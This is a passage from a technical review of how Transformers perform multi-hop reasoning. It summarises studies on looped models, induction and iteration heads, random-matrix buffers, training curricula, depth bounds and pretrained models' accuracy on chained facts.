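But when both prompts contain the same cycle, the test can't distinguish a state that holds the current node from one that holds other information about the route. That requires prompts with different links, which Sesodia and colleagues also tested. The model continued from the copied node along the new prompt's edges in only one of five runs, and the two-layer block with 16 iterations never did. This counts against the simplest account, in which the state stores the current node's name and each iteration looks that name up again. The state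 may instead refer to a position in the list of edges, which would be useless in a list with a different order, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Overwriting and ageing

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) describe a trained model that does behave like a register. They studied two types of looped Transformer, both with three shared layers and two heads per layer. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "parent of", and the model has to apply the relations in order. Unlike in the pair task, the model learns in training where each relation leads and stores this in its weights. It uses the prompt to look up the next relation.

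The first type receives the original input again in every iteration. It keeps the current entity at the final position and replaces it each time. Applying the model's own output weights at that position gave the right entity after every hop, even on prompts of 15 tokens, although training prompts had at most 12. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state there with one from another prompt, the model applied the original prompt's next relation to the other prompt's entity. Most runs of the cycle task did not show this result. The model used the same position for every hop, so a trained network can reuse storage by overwriting it.

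The model also has to avoid applying the same relation twice, which it does by changing the relation's vector after using it. Liang and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors of unused and used relations and found a single direction that controls selection. At the 14th hop of a 20-token prompt, substituting the used version of a relation reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

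The second type of model embeds the input only once. It stores the intermediate entities across the prompt, with each relation's position coming to hold the entity that relation leads to. The entities stay at those positions, but after further iterations the next step could no longer use them. The output weights could still identify an early entity 96.9% of the time, yet the score for the correct next hop had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding another shared direction raised that score to 0.698.

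Each direction adds the same label to any item and leaves the item itself where it was, so neither is a buffer in Wang and colleagues' sense. Labels work here because the items are at different positions, and a head can restrict its attention to positions with the right label. They wouldn't work for several results in one vector, because nothing would show which result a label belonged to. A model that collects everything at the final position needs different subspaces, different strengths or erasure.

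Because the first type overwrites earlier entities, it has none to return to after an error, and Liang and colleagues saw no lasting recovery after a first error. On prompts of 30 tokens, the state at the final position deteriorated. Replacing it with the state from a matching 20-token prompt raised accuracy on the next hop from 5.5% to 83.6%, averaged over hops 12 to 19. Liang and colleagues also warn that a correct answer doesn't always mean the model followed every step. On arithmetic tasks where different intermediate values can lead to the same result, some models answered correctly even though their early intermediate values were hard to recover.

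*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a problem that resembles the conflict between the two kernel conditions. Its looped model also learns single facts and two-hop chains in its weights. The intermediate entity is available before the second iteration, and the block can recall any single fact in one iteration, yet the model still combines facts imperfectly, particularly outside its training distribution. The paper notes that the block reads clean token embeddings in the first iteration but noisy hidden states in the second. Sharing weights therefore removes the need to learn a lookup twice, but it requires the block to return each result in the form the lookup takes as input.

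It is less clear whether the heads in larger looped models keep the same role throughout. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compares each head's attention pattern across iterations. About half of the change was common to all heads, and its size closely followed the size of the change in the hidden state (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99). This would be expected if the heads kept their roles and only their input changed, though a correlation can't rule out more specialized changes. Sesodia and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model, which found little evidence of one reasoning step per iteration. They trained their own models, which have at most about 26 million parameters, on a single task with a definite answer at every step, and they don't claim that the pattern forms without these conditions.

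### Chain of thought as reuse of storage

The other way to reuse storage is to write down each result as a token. In the single-pass circuit, b·W_vo(1) shares a position with a. When the model writes b, the new position starts with only b, in the plain form that layer 1 can already read. The same two layers then find c. Wang and colleagues conclude that two layers are enough for any number of steps, because each new token replaces the old contents of the same buffers. They support this conclusion with a diagram of the information flow, and it also follows directly from the one-hop derivation.

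Writing a token combines the advantages of both fixes for interference. The new position does not contain a, as if the model had erased it, but a is still available at its own position. Writing also removes noise, because the model has to choose one token and the next pass starts from that token's exact embedding. An error disappears unless it is large enough to change the choice. However, each hop requires an extra forward pass.

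*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit of this kind in trained models. Its tasks start with inputs x₁ to x_L and an end marker. The model then writes a series of states, each depending on the previous state and the next input. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so the inputs 1, 0, 1 lead to the states 1, 1, 0.

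To write state t, the model needs the previous state and x_t. The previous state is the token it has just written. It finds x_t in two layers:

- The head in layer 1 attends to the end marker and copies its position, L + 1.
- The feed-forward network subtracts this from the current position, L + t, and adds 1, which gives t.
- The head in layer 2 attends to position t and copies x_t.
- The second feed-forward network combines x_t with the previous state.

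For the third state of a three-token input, the current position is 6 and the marker is at 4, so the head attends to position 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

Cabannes and colleagues trained models with two layers, one head per layer and a width of 128 on inputs of up to 32 tokens. On the parity task, the attention patterns matched this description, and for inputs of a given length they hardly varied with the content. The retrieval was also separate from the step itself. After training a model only to copy its input, they retrained just the second feed-forward network, and the model reached 100% accuracy on parity.

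The iteration head reuses storage as Wang and colleagues describe, but it isn't an induction head. It attends to a position calculated from other positions, regardless of the token there. Chain of thought therefore doesn't have to consist of repeated induction either. The operation depends on the task, but both circuits always return the current result to the same place.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* shows that training can find such a circuit for paths in trees. The model receives each edge as one vector, with the parent in the first half and the child in the second. This makes the first layer of the usual circuit unnecessary, so a single layer is enough. To climb from the goal to the root, the model compares the current node with the child in every edge, then outputs the edge whose child matches. The parent in that edge becomes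 the current node for the next step.

For this backward task, the paper fixes all the weights except one matrix B, which determines the matching. If the columns of A are the node embeddings, the ideal B satisfies

Aᵀ·B·A = α·I,

so each node matches itself with strength α and no other node at all. As α grows, the attention becomes sharper and the output approaches the correct path. This is the kernel condition again, but one matrix now serves every step. The proof shows that gradient descent approaches this solution and that the trained model works on trees it hasn't seen.

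Reversing the written path so that it runs from root to goal takes two heads. One finds the next node, and the other detects when the path has reached the root and switches to the second stage. So even when the steps are written out, the harder task needs something besides the lookup.

These results support the claim that single-pass reasoning can reuse the same lookup weights for each hop if each result returns in the same form as the original query. They don't show that training will produce such a loop inside a forward pass, because in both the iteration-head experiments and the proof, the model is trained to output the correct intermediate results. A single-pass model is usually trained only on the final answer and has to learn the intermediate steps without being shown them.

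Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can reproduce m steps of another model's chain of thought in one pass of m iterations, given m dummy tokens after the prompt. A counter determines when each position updates. In each iteration, the next dummy position takes the previous position's output, converts it into a clean token embedding and stores it, while earlier positions stay unchanged. Every iteration uses the same weights, and the results stay separate because each has its own position. The nearest trained example is the second type of model that Liang and colleagues studied, which stores each intermediate entity at the position of a different relation.

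## What training experiments show about one step and many

If a chain were just a stack of single steps, anything that helps a model learn one step should also help it learn several. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying a change to the weights that helps models with one-step tasks to two-hop chains. They compared it with a change of their own, which gives each copied item a new buffer.

### An identity matrix or a random one

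*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adsera, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) deals with puzzles in which only the pattern matters. In one of them, the model has to complete a row so that it contains the same symbols as the row above. The test puzzles share no symbols with the training puzzles, so the model has to recognize that two symbols are the same without having learned anything about either.

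In every layer, this identity method replaces

W_qk with W_qk + α·I, and W_vo with W_vo + β·I,

where I is the identity matrix and α and β are two numbers that the model adjusts during training. If α is positive, the first addition raises a head's score for any position that holds the head's own token in plain form. The model then doesn't have to learn this comparison from scratch.

Wang and colleagues argue that the second addition does harm in a chain. After layer 0 has joined the pair [a][b], the position of b normally holds

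a·W_vo + b.

With the identity method it holds

a·W_vo + (β·a + b).

The position now holds a and b in the same plain form, and they differ only in strength. A later head that looks for b in that form will also pick up some of a.

Their alternative, the random-matrix method, replaces W_vo(l) with W_vo(l) + β(l)·Z(l) and W_qk(l) with W_qk(l) + α(l)·Z(l−1). Each Z is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout training, so the model again learns only α and β. The position of b now holds

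a·W_vo + β·a·Z + b.

By the lemma about random matrices, a·Z looks unrelated to b, so a is stored in an additional buffer without interfering with b. The next layer's query-key matrix contains the same Z, so that layer can read the buffer from the start.

### What the two methods achieved

Wang and colleagues tested a three-layer model like the one that had learned two hops perfectly, but trained it on 30,000 sequences instead of 200,000. They ran each setting with five random seeds. Without either method, the model did poorly even on test sequences made of familiar tokens. The identity method made no difference at any starting value they tried. The random-matrix method greatly improved generalization, as long as α and β started with the same sign or α started at zero.

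The difference in results must come from what the added matrices do, not from the number of added parameters or from bypassing the narrow 64-dimensional head. Both methods add only six trainable numbers to this model, and both allow the bypass because I and Z are as wide as the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues also tried both methods on PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic questions with true-or-false answers. They trained GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads per layer) on 500,000 generated questions that each took three steps. With the random-matrix method, the model needed 75% fewer training iterations to generalize than the unmodified model. When they inserted random tokens into the test questions, the models with identity matrices performed worst, and those with random matrices did as well as the unmodified model. This suggests that the random-matrix method speeds up learning without making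 the solution more robust.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues report significant improvements on seven datasets, including PrOntoQA, LogicAsker and LogicInference, with only 132 added parameters. The GPT-2 experiment in the preprint added 288 parameters, one α and one β for each of the 144 heads, so some of the set-up changed between versions. Improvement on seven datasets makes it less likely that the gain is specific to one of them, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from separate buffers.

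### Does this count against stacking?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a method which improves single-step reasoning may not help with several steps, and that chains are therefore not stacks of single steps. The result counts against a strict version of stacking, in which the steps are independent and fit together without adjustment. But the random-matrix method adds only a separate place to write and a way to read from it, which is not a new kind of operation, so someone who thinks chains are repeated matching with separate addresses would have expected it to help.

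The conclusion also assumes that the identity method would help with one hop on these same prompts. The October 2024 preprint describes no such run, and there is some reason to doubt the assumption. In the first hop, the final a should attend to b in the pair [a][b]. The added α·I raises the score of b's position by about αβ, because that position holds β·a, but it raises the score of the position of a itself by about α. With β at 0.05, a starting value from the GPT-2 experiment, the increase for a is 20 times the increase for b. This would suit a puzzle about whether two symbols are the same, but here the head needs the token that came after a.

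The random-matrix method pushes in the right direction. At b's position, the extra score is

α·β·a·Z·Zᵀ·aᵀ ≈ αβ,

while at a's own position it is α·a·Z·aᵀ, which averages zero. So the random-matrix method may well be the better aid for a single hop too. In that case, the experiment would show that lookups need separate addresses from the first hop on, which the induction circuit already implies, and nothing about a difference between one step and many. Running both methods on one-hop prompts would settle this.

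The same formula explains why the signs of α and β matter. If they are opposite, αβ is negative and the head initially attends away from the position it should find. If α starts at zero, the head has no initial bias towards or away from that position, but training can immediately move α towards the sign of β.

The formula helps less with the second hop. Layer 1 stores b partly as b·Z(1), and layer 0 has stored the b in [b][c] partly as b·Z(0). To match the two, layer 2's query-key matrix would have to contain Z(1)ᵀ·Z(0), but the published formula adds only Z(1). The resulting product, Z(1)·Z(1)·Z(0)ᵀ, has no strong diagonal. Unless the code differs from the formula, the method gives the second hop a new place to store b, but training must still learn how layer 2 matches it. Much of the benefit could then come from making the first hop easier to learn, so that training has only the second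 left to find.

### Easier training or a clue to the mechanism

The unmodified model can learn two hops when trained on 200,000 sequences, so it doesn't need the random matrices to represent a solution. The matrices change how easily training finds one. They might do that for reasons unrelated to buffers, for example by adding useful noise.

The sign condition is good evidence against this explanation. If Z is random, −Z is random in the same way, so two unrelated random matrices would help equally whatever the signs of α and β. The signs can matter only because W_vo and the next layer's W_qk share a matrix, which suggests that the improvement comes from the match between them.

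A more direct control would draw the matrix in W_qk independently of the one in W_vo. This would keep the amount of randomness and the number of parameters the same but remove the match between the two matrices. If the gain survived, the buffer explanation would be wrong. A second control could use one Z for all layers, to test whether the hops need different buffers or just one that is separate from the plain form. A third could set β to zero after training. If the model still worked, the extra buffers would have helped with training without being part of the finished circuit. The preprint includes none of these controls.

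### Learning chains of memorized facts

Teaching the steps in order is a more direct way to test whether learning one step helps with the next. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, does this with facts that the model memorizes in training. A fact might be that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, and a two-hop question would ask for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The model has to answer immediately, without first naming Robert.

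Yao and colleagues arranged the people in five levels. Every relation leads from a person to a random person one level up, and every question starts at the bottom, so questions can have up to four hops. One of their two datasets has 500 people and 20 relations, and the other has 250 people and 10 relations. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on all the individual facts and some of the questions, then tested them on held-out questions.

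The models learned two, three and even four hops with an accuracy of nearly 100%, but the longer chains took far more questions. The table gives the smallest training set that Yao and colleagues tried with which accuracy exceeded 80%:

| Dataset | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

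On the larger dataset, accuracy jumped from 6.3% with one million four-hop training questions to 100% with two million. Neither starting from a pretrained GPT-2 nor using larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, removed the growth in required training data.

Yao and colleagues describe the growth in training data as exponential in the number of hops. Their data fit this description but cover only three chain lengths, and the two-hop figures are upper limits because the researchers tried no smaller training sets. Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by the number of relations, but multiplies the number needed for training by only about half as much, so the share the model has to see falls from 50% at two hops to 12.5% at four on the larger dataset. The model needs a lot of data to learn this way, but it isn't memorizing the answers.

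To find the cause, Yao and colleagues limited the first two relations of the four-hop questions to a single choice each. The model then needed only 20,000 questions. They conclude that the amount of training data needed depends on the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. However, with the first two relations fixed, each of the 100 people at the bottom always leads to the same person two levels up. The model could learn those two hops as one fact, turning the four-hop task into a three-hop task with a fixed first relation. The experiment therefore changes both the number of combinations and the effective length of the chain.

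### Successive people in successive layers

Yao and colleagues then probed the model that had learned four hops on the larger dataset. The probes recovered all the intermediate people from the last token of the prompt but did badly at the other positions after the person's name, so the model seems to work through the chain at the last token.

Their patching experiment shows that the model uses this information. To test the second person in a chain, for instance, they chose another question whose chain had a different second person but the same first, third and fourth. They copied the residual stream at the last token from that question into the original one, one layer at a time. The swap should spoil the answer if the model still has to look up the next fact about the second person, but not if it has already moved on to the third, who is the same in both questions.

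Replacing the first person had the most effect in the first layer and little effect later. The second person mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later people mattered in deeper layers. This is strong evidence that this model performs the lookups in series and uses each result only until the next lookup.

These lookups aren't induction steps, though. The prompt never mentions Robert or his teacher, so an induction head would have nothing to match. The model has to combine Robert with the relation "teacher" and retrieve the answer from its weights. Unlike an induction circuit, a memorized table doesn't work for people who never appeared in training. The experiment therefore supports the repeated-lookup account's claim that the lookups happen in sequence, but not its claim that each one works by matching a repeated token.

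It also can't show that a lookup learned for one hop carries over to another. Every question starts at the bottom level, so a fact about someone on the second level is used only for the second hop. The model can keep each level's facts in a different layer and never has to use the same fact at two depths. In the pair task, by contrast, any pair can appear at any point in the chain.

### Teaching the shorter chains first

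In the curriculum, the model first learned two-hop questions, then two- and three-hop questions together, and finally all three lengths. For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained other models on the same mixture from the beginning, for the same total number of steps. They made sure that no shorter training question was part of a longer test question.

| Task on the larger dataset | Questions of that length | From the beginning, mixed | Curriculum |
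|---|---|---|---|
| Three hops | 40,000 | 11.2% | 96.3% |
| Four hops | 100,000 | 3.7% | 100% |

Mixing halved the number of four-hop questions needed on the smaller dataset. But on the larger one, four hops still took two million questions with the mixture, compared with 100,000 with the curriculum. The curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, but its total of 232,000 is only about an eighth of two million.

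Training order also changed how the circuits formed. Without a curriculum, the parts of the model that handle the first, second and third person appeared together around step 17,000 of 40,000, each in its own layers. With the curriculum, the part for the first person appeared during the two-hop stage, and each later stage added another on top.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that learning one step helps with the next. It gives some support to the stacking view, because the model kept its earlier lookups and built on them. But after learning three hops, the model still needed between 40,000 and 100,000 four-hop questions to exceed 80% accuracy. It had already memorized every individual fact, but it still had to learn to connect the fourth hop to the others.

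The curriculum result also bears on the random-matrix experiment. In the curriculum experiment, the architecture and questions stayed the same, and the order of the questions alone made the difference between 3.7% and 100%. Training can be so sensitive to this kind of help that a large gain in data efficiency is weak evidence by itself of how the finished model works.

### The bound on depth times width

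Yao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the model takes one layer after another. Suppose a Transformer has L layers, H heads per layer, a width of d, and p bits for each number. If its attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, and there are at least k + 2 people, then for some set of relations it can answer k-hop questions only if

L ≥ k / (8·p·d·H).

The proof splits the work between two people. Alice has the relations, which come first in the question, and Bob has the starting person. Because of the causal mask, Alice can compute everything up to the starting person alone. Bob then has to process the last four tokens. Since the attention pattern is the same for every starting person, Alice can work out what each head would copy from her part and send it to him. Her message takes at most 4·L·H·p·d bits.

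From those bits, Bob must be able to work out where the whole chain of relations leads from any starting person. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can be combined in at least 1.5ᵏ ways, each with a different overall effect. Telling these effects apart takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the bound.

The bound is far too weak to explain why four hops should occupy successive layers in the trained models. With 32-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than about 2.4 million hops. The bound describes how the product of depth, width, heads and precision must grow for very long chains.

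A test of depth on the smaller dataset is more informative:

| Layers | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The models needed one more layer than the number of hops to exceed 90%. This fits serial lookup, but Yao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they used amounts of data just large enough for a 12-layer model. A shallower model might succeed with more data or greater width, as the three-layer models on the pair task managed three hops once they were wide enough.

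### Why facts in the prompt are different

The theorem is compatible with the result that logarithmic depth is enough for the k-hop task. Its main assumption is that the attention pattern can't depend on the starting item, which rules out the heads that solve the k-hop task by searching the prompt for that item. Yao and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for memorized facts, because they see no obvious way for attention that depends on the person to help, but they leave open whether the theorem holds without it.

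To take a shortcut, a model would also have to store much more at each position when the facts are memorized than when they are in the prompt, though doubling is still conceivable. When the prompt contains a→b and b→c, joining them gives one new link, a→c, which a position can hold as a single pointer. In a question about memorized facts, the prompt contains "teacher" and "instructor", and each word stands for a whole map from people to people. To join the two maps before the starting person arrives, a position would have to record where each of the 100 possible people ends up.

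This obstacle disappears with very few people, because a position can store a map between five people and neighbouring maps can combine in pairs. Yao and colleagues point out that even then, the depth has to grow with the length of the chain if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, though the conjecture doesn't determine how fast.

### Curricula that double the chain

A curriculum can also help a Transformer learn a solution that isn't serial. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies how a Transformer can learn to apply a mapping k times in a row when a number of layers proportional to log k would be enough. The paper proves a lower bound for statistical-query learners, which learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples, roughly as gradient descent on large batches does. If such a learner sees only the final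 answers and has a realistic amount of computation, it needs at least N^Ω(k) examples, where N measures the size of the problem and Ω(k) is an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k.

So a shallow solution can exist but be practically impossible to learn from final answers alone. Yao and colleagues saw similar growth in a different task, using models with more than enough layers.

With the right curriculum, the number of training examples needed falls to a polynomial in N and k. The chains double in length from one stage to the next, so the model learns one hop, then two, four and eight. Layer ℓ computes the result after 2^(ℓ−1) hops, so at each new stage the next layer can produce the answer by joining two results from the layer below. This method is called pointer doubling, and the curriculum provides a training signal for every layer. The proof covers a particular training procedure,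 so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would behave the same way.

A curriculum that adds one hop at a time, like that of Yao and colleagues, rewards a layer for making one more lookup, while a doubling curriculum rewards it for joining two stretches of the chain that are already resolved. The order of the examples might therefore affect which algorithm the model learns, as well as how quickly. One could test this by training the same architecture on the same prompts with each curriculum, then tracing where the intermediate results appear.

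## What pretrained language models do

Most of the models discussed so far were trained almost entirely on chains. Training on ordinary text puts less pressure on a model to develop a circuit for chains, because people who write about linked facts usually state the links. How many hops a model trained this way can make partly determines whether any of the three accounts fits it.

### How many hops current models can make

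*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off so that they answered without a chain of thought. The questions combined up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. In one version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. In another, the model had to answer from memory, and the researchers counted only chains whose individual facts it could recall.

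When the facts were in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron solved all the two-hop chains and at least 94% of the three-hop chains. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, where the other two did no better than chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they solved only 37–64% of two-hop chains and at most 12% of chains with four or more hops.

This is a large improvement on the 2024 trial by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mostly failed at four hops. That trial, whose prompt listed bare letters instead of named relations, is now only of historical interest. *ImplicitHop* covers only open models, so it doesn't show how the successors of those three models would do.

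Accuracy alone doesn't identify the mechanism. Kimi solved 99% of three-hop chains, so if every hop carried the same small risk of error, it should solve about 98% of six-hop chains. Its accuracy on longer chains falls below that prediction, so something else must limit it, which could be the number of layers, their width or the model's ability to recognize what the question requires. These models have dozens of layers, so they solve far fewer hops than one per layer would allow, and fewer still than pointer doubling would allow.

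Accuracy also depends heavily on the form of the task. Detkov and colleagues gave models random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes, with an average of three links per node, and asked them to name a node at an exact distance from a starting node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost always named a direct neighbour correctly, but at a distance of two their accuracy was between 9% and 40%. By a rough calculation, a node picked at random would be right about 15% of the time. This task is harder than following a simple chain because the paths branch and the model has to exclude nodes that it can also reach in one hop.

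*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests how much of this ability comes from ordinary text, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters that had been pretrained on about a trillion tokens and not trained further. The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

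The same models were almost perfect when one sentence contained the answer. Some had Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens and so make it easier to join the members of a pair, but these models did not become reliable at two hops either. The models therefore seem to have difficulty connecting the hops, not joining pairs or looking up a single fact.

### Guessing between chains

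A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making two hops. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used prompts which said, for example, that species A is in genus B and genus B belongs to family C, then asked for the family of A. Their six templates covered family relations, places, biology and time zones. The places and species had invented names so the model couldn't rely on facts learned in training. For each prompt, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer as the next token.

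Llama 2 7B did well when the prompt contained only one chain. When Guo and colleagues added a second, unrelated chain, the probability of the right answer fell by about half on every topic. With more chains, the right answer's probability stayed close to the average for the wrong end items. The model evidently favored items at the ends of chains but did not identify the relevant chain. Its success with a single chain is therefore not evidence of two-hop reasoning, because the prompt contained only one end item.

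Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B gave similar results with one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama and Qwen assigned a higher probability to the right answer, while OLMo assigned a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama and Qwen, the two stronger models, were close to learning the task.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with the right chain and one distracting chain. After 1,000 training steps, the model gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains, although it had never trained on more than two. So it had learned a method that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. To find out what the method might be, they studied a much smaller model.

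### How a small model stopped guessing

The small model had three layers, one attention head per layer and a width of 256. Each prompt contained five interleaved two-hop chains, and the first pair of a chain always came before the second. The prompts used only 30 different tokens, which took new roles each time, so the model couldn't memorize which token led to which. Skipping the feed-forward networks left the accuracy almost unchanged.

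In the first 400 or so training steps, the model learned to guess among the five end items, as Llama 2 had done. Around step 800, it suddenly began to get nearly every answer right.

The early circuit works by elimination. Suppose the prompt contains a→b, b→c, d→e and e→f. The second members are b, c, e and f, but b and e are also first members, so only c and f can end a chain. In the second layer, each second member attends equally to all the first members before it and copies a mixture of them. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the second members. Each second member raises the score of its own token and lowers the scores of the first members it has copied. For b and e, the increases and decreases cancel out, which leaves c and f with the highest scores.

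The query does not affect this choice, since the model would split its guess between c and f the same way if the query were d. At step 400, an end token's contribution raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of intermediate tokens before it by 1.55, but had almost no effect on intermediate tokens after it. This shows that the subtraction depends on what is in the prompt rather than on memorized pairs of tokens.

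In the final circuit, which Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism, the first layer joins the pairs and each later layer makes one hop along the chain.

To explain the sudden change, Guo and colleagues reduced this circuit to three numbers. α measures how strongly the first layer joins pairs, β how strongly the second layer makes the first hop, and γ how strongly the third makes the second hop. With

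S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M),

which is the softmax weight of an item with score u among M rivals that score zero, the shares of attention on the right positions are

w₁ = S(α, N),

w₂ = S(β·w₁, 2N),

w₃ = S(γ·w₁·w₂, 2N).

N depends on the length of the prompt. When α, β and γ are zero, w₁ and w₂ are small and their product is well below 1%. Increasing γ therefore has almost no effect until the first two steps start to work, and improving those steps has little effect while γ is small.

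When Guo and colleagues trained this reduced model, its loss hardly changed for 1,000 steps, then fell abruptly as all three numbers rose together. It had no early period of guessing because they had left out the guessing circuit. The result shows that a chain of lookups can by itself produce a sudden improvement. It doesn't identify which chain the full model learned, since any circuit with three interdependent steps would probably behave similarly. Evidence about that chain comes from the attention patterns.

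### Sequential query and double induction

Guo and colleagues contrast their circuit with one that they call the double induction head. They derive it from the theoretical construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky and describe it as hypothetical, because they didn't observe it in their model. For the pairs a→b and b→c and the query a, the two circuits work as follows:

| Layer | Sequential query (observed) | Double induction head (hypothetical) |
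|---|---|---|
| 1 | The position of b receives a, and the position of c receives b | The same |
| 2 | The query uses a to find the position of b, and copies b | The position of c uses the b it holds to find the earlier b, and copies a from there |
| 3 | The query uses b to find the position of c, and copies c | The query uses a to find the position of c, which now holds a, and copies c |

In the sequential circuit, all computation after the first layer happens at the query. In the double induction circuit, the position of c connects the two pairs without information from the query, and the query needs only one lookup. The sequential circuit supports the repeated-lookup account, while the double induction circuit is the smallest case of the parallel account.

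The model could have learned either circuit, since both need three layers for two hops and the order of the pairs allowed the position of c to attend to the earlier b. This result is therefore more informative than the one from the tree model, whose analysed prompts listed the edges in an order that prevented some of the parallel work. But because the parallel circuit saves no layers at two hops, we can't infer from this result what the model would do on a longer chain with too few layers.

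Guo and colleagues also provide some evidence for buffers. They compared the vectors that the heads copied with the plain embeddings of the same tokens, and found a similarity lower than the roughly 0.06 expected for unrelated vectors of this width. The model therefore doesn't write b in the plain form in which it holds a. The kernel condition in Wang and colleagues' analysis had left open the possibility that their own model does. The comparison shows that the model stores the copied information separately from the embeddings, but not that each layer has a different buffer.

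Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 guesses by elimination and that fine-tuning teaches it the sequential query. They didn't trace the large model's heads, so their evidence for both claims is its output probabilities. Success with five chains doesn't favour the sequential query, since a double induction head would also be unaffected by the number of distracting chains. Patching the position of c before the query arrives could test which mechanism the model uses. In the parallel circuit, that position already holds a, so replacing a should change the answer.

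### Matching tokens or positions

Researchers have examined in more detail what large pretrained models match in a single hop. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to bind each person to the right food to answer who loves pie. Studies with only two or three such groups found that models looked up an item by its position in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this on longer lists in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

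They used activation patching with pairs of prompts in which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. In a short version, the two prompts contain these groups:

| Group | First prompt (asks what Tim loves) | Second prompt (asks what Ann loves) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The experimenters copy the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector contains a position, the model should look up the second group and answer "jam". If it contains the name Ann, the model should match that name and answer "ale". If it contains a direct pointer to pie, the model should answer "pie".

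In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it referred to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, suggesting that position indicated the right group only roughly. The name and the pointer were much more precise and compensated for this.

Matching the name works like an induction head, because the position of the food can hold a copy of the person's name. This fails when the question is who loves tea, because the causal mask prevents the position of Tim from receiving information from tea, which comes later. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model must therefore first retrieve a pointer to Tim and then use it to find him. A deduction head solves a similar problem by copying the earlier item directly from the later position. In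 these pretrained models, a single hop can apparently take two lookups, which is another reason not to infer the number of hops from the number of layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer was simply the answer. They patched in a vector from a second prompt, whose answer did not appear in the first. The model did not give the second prompt's answer when they patched at the layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later, so the earlier vector held something the model still had to look up.

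Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula, in which the score of the item in group i is

w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the position, the matching name and the pointer. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for the name and the pointer also vary with the group. The next table shows how well different versions of the formula reproduced the answer probabilities of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters when each group had three items, where 1 is a perfect match.

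| Version | Answer is first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the token match | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

No single mechanism comes close to explaining the model's behavior. Assuming an exact position predicts its answers slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because the model represents position only vaguely. But leaving position out also makes the predictions much worse, whichever item the question asks for. The token match matters mainly when the answer comes last in its group, as it does in the pair task.

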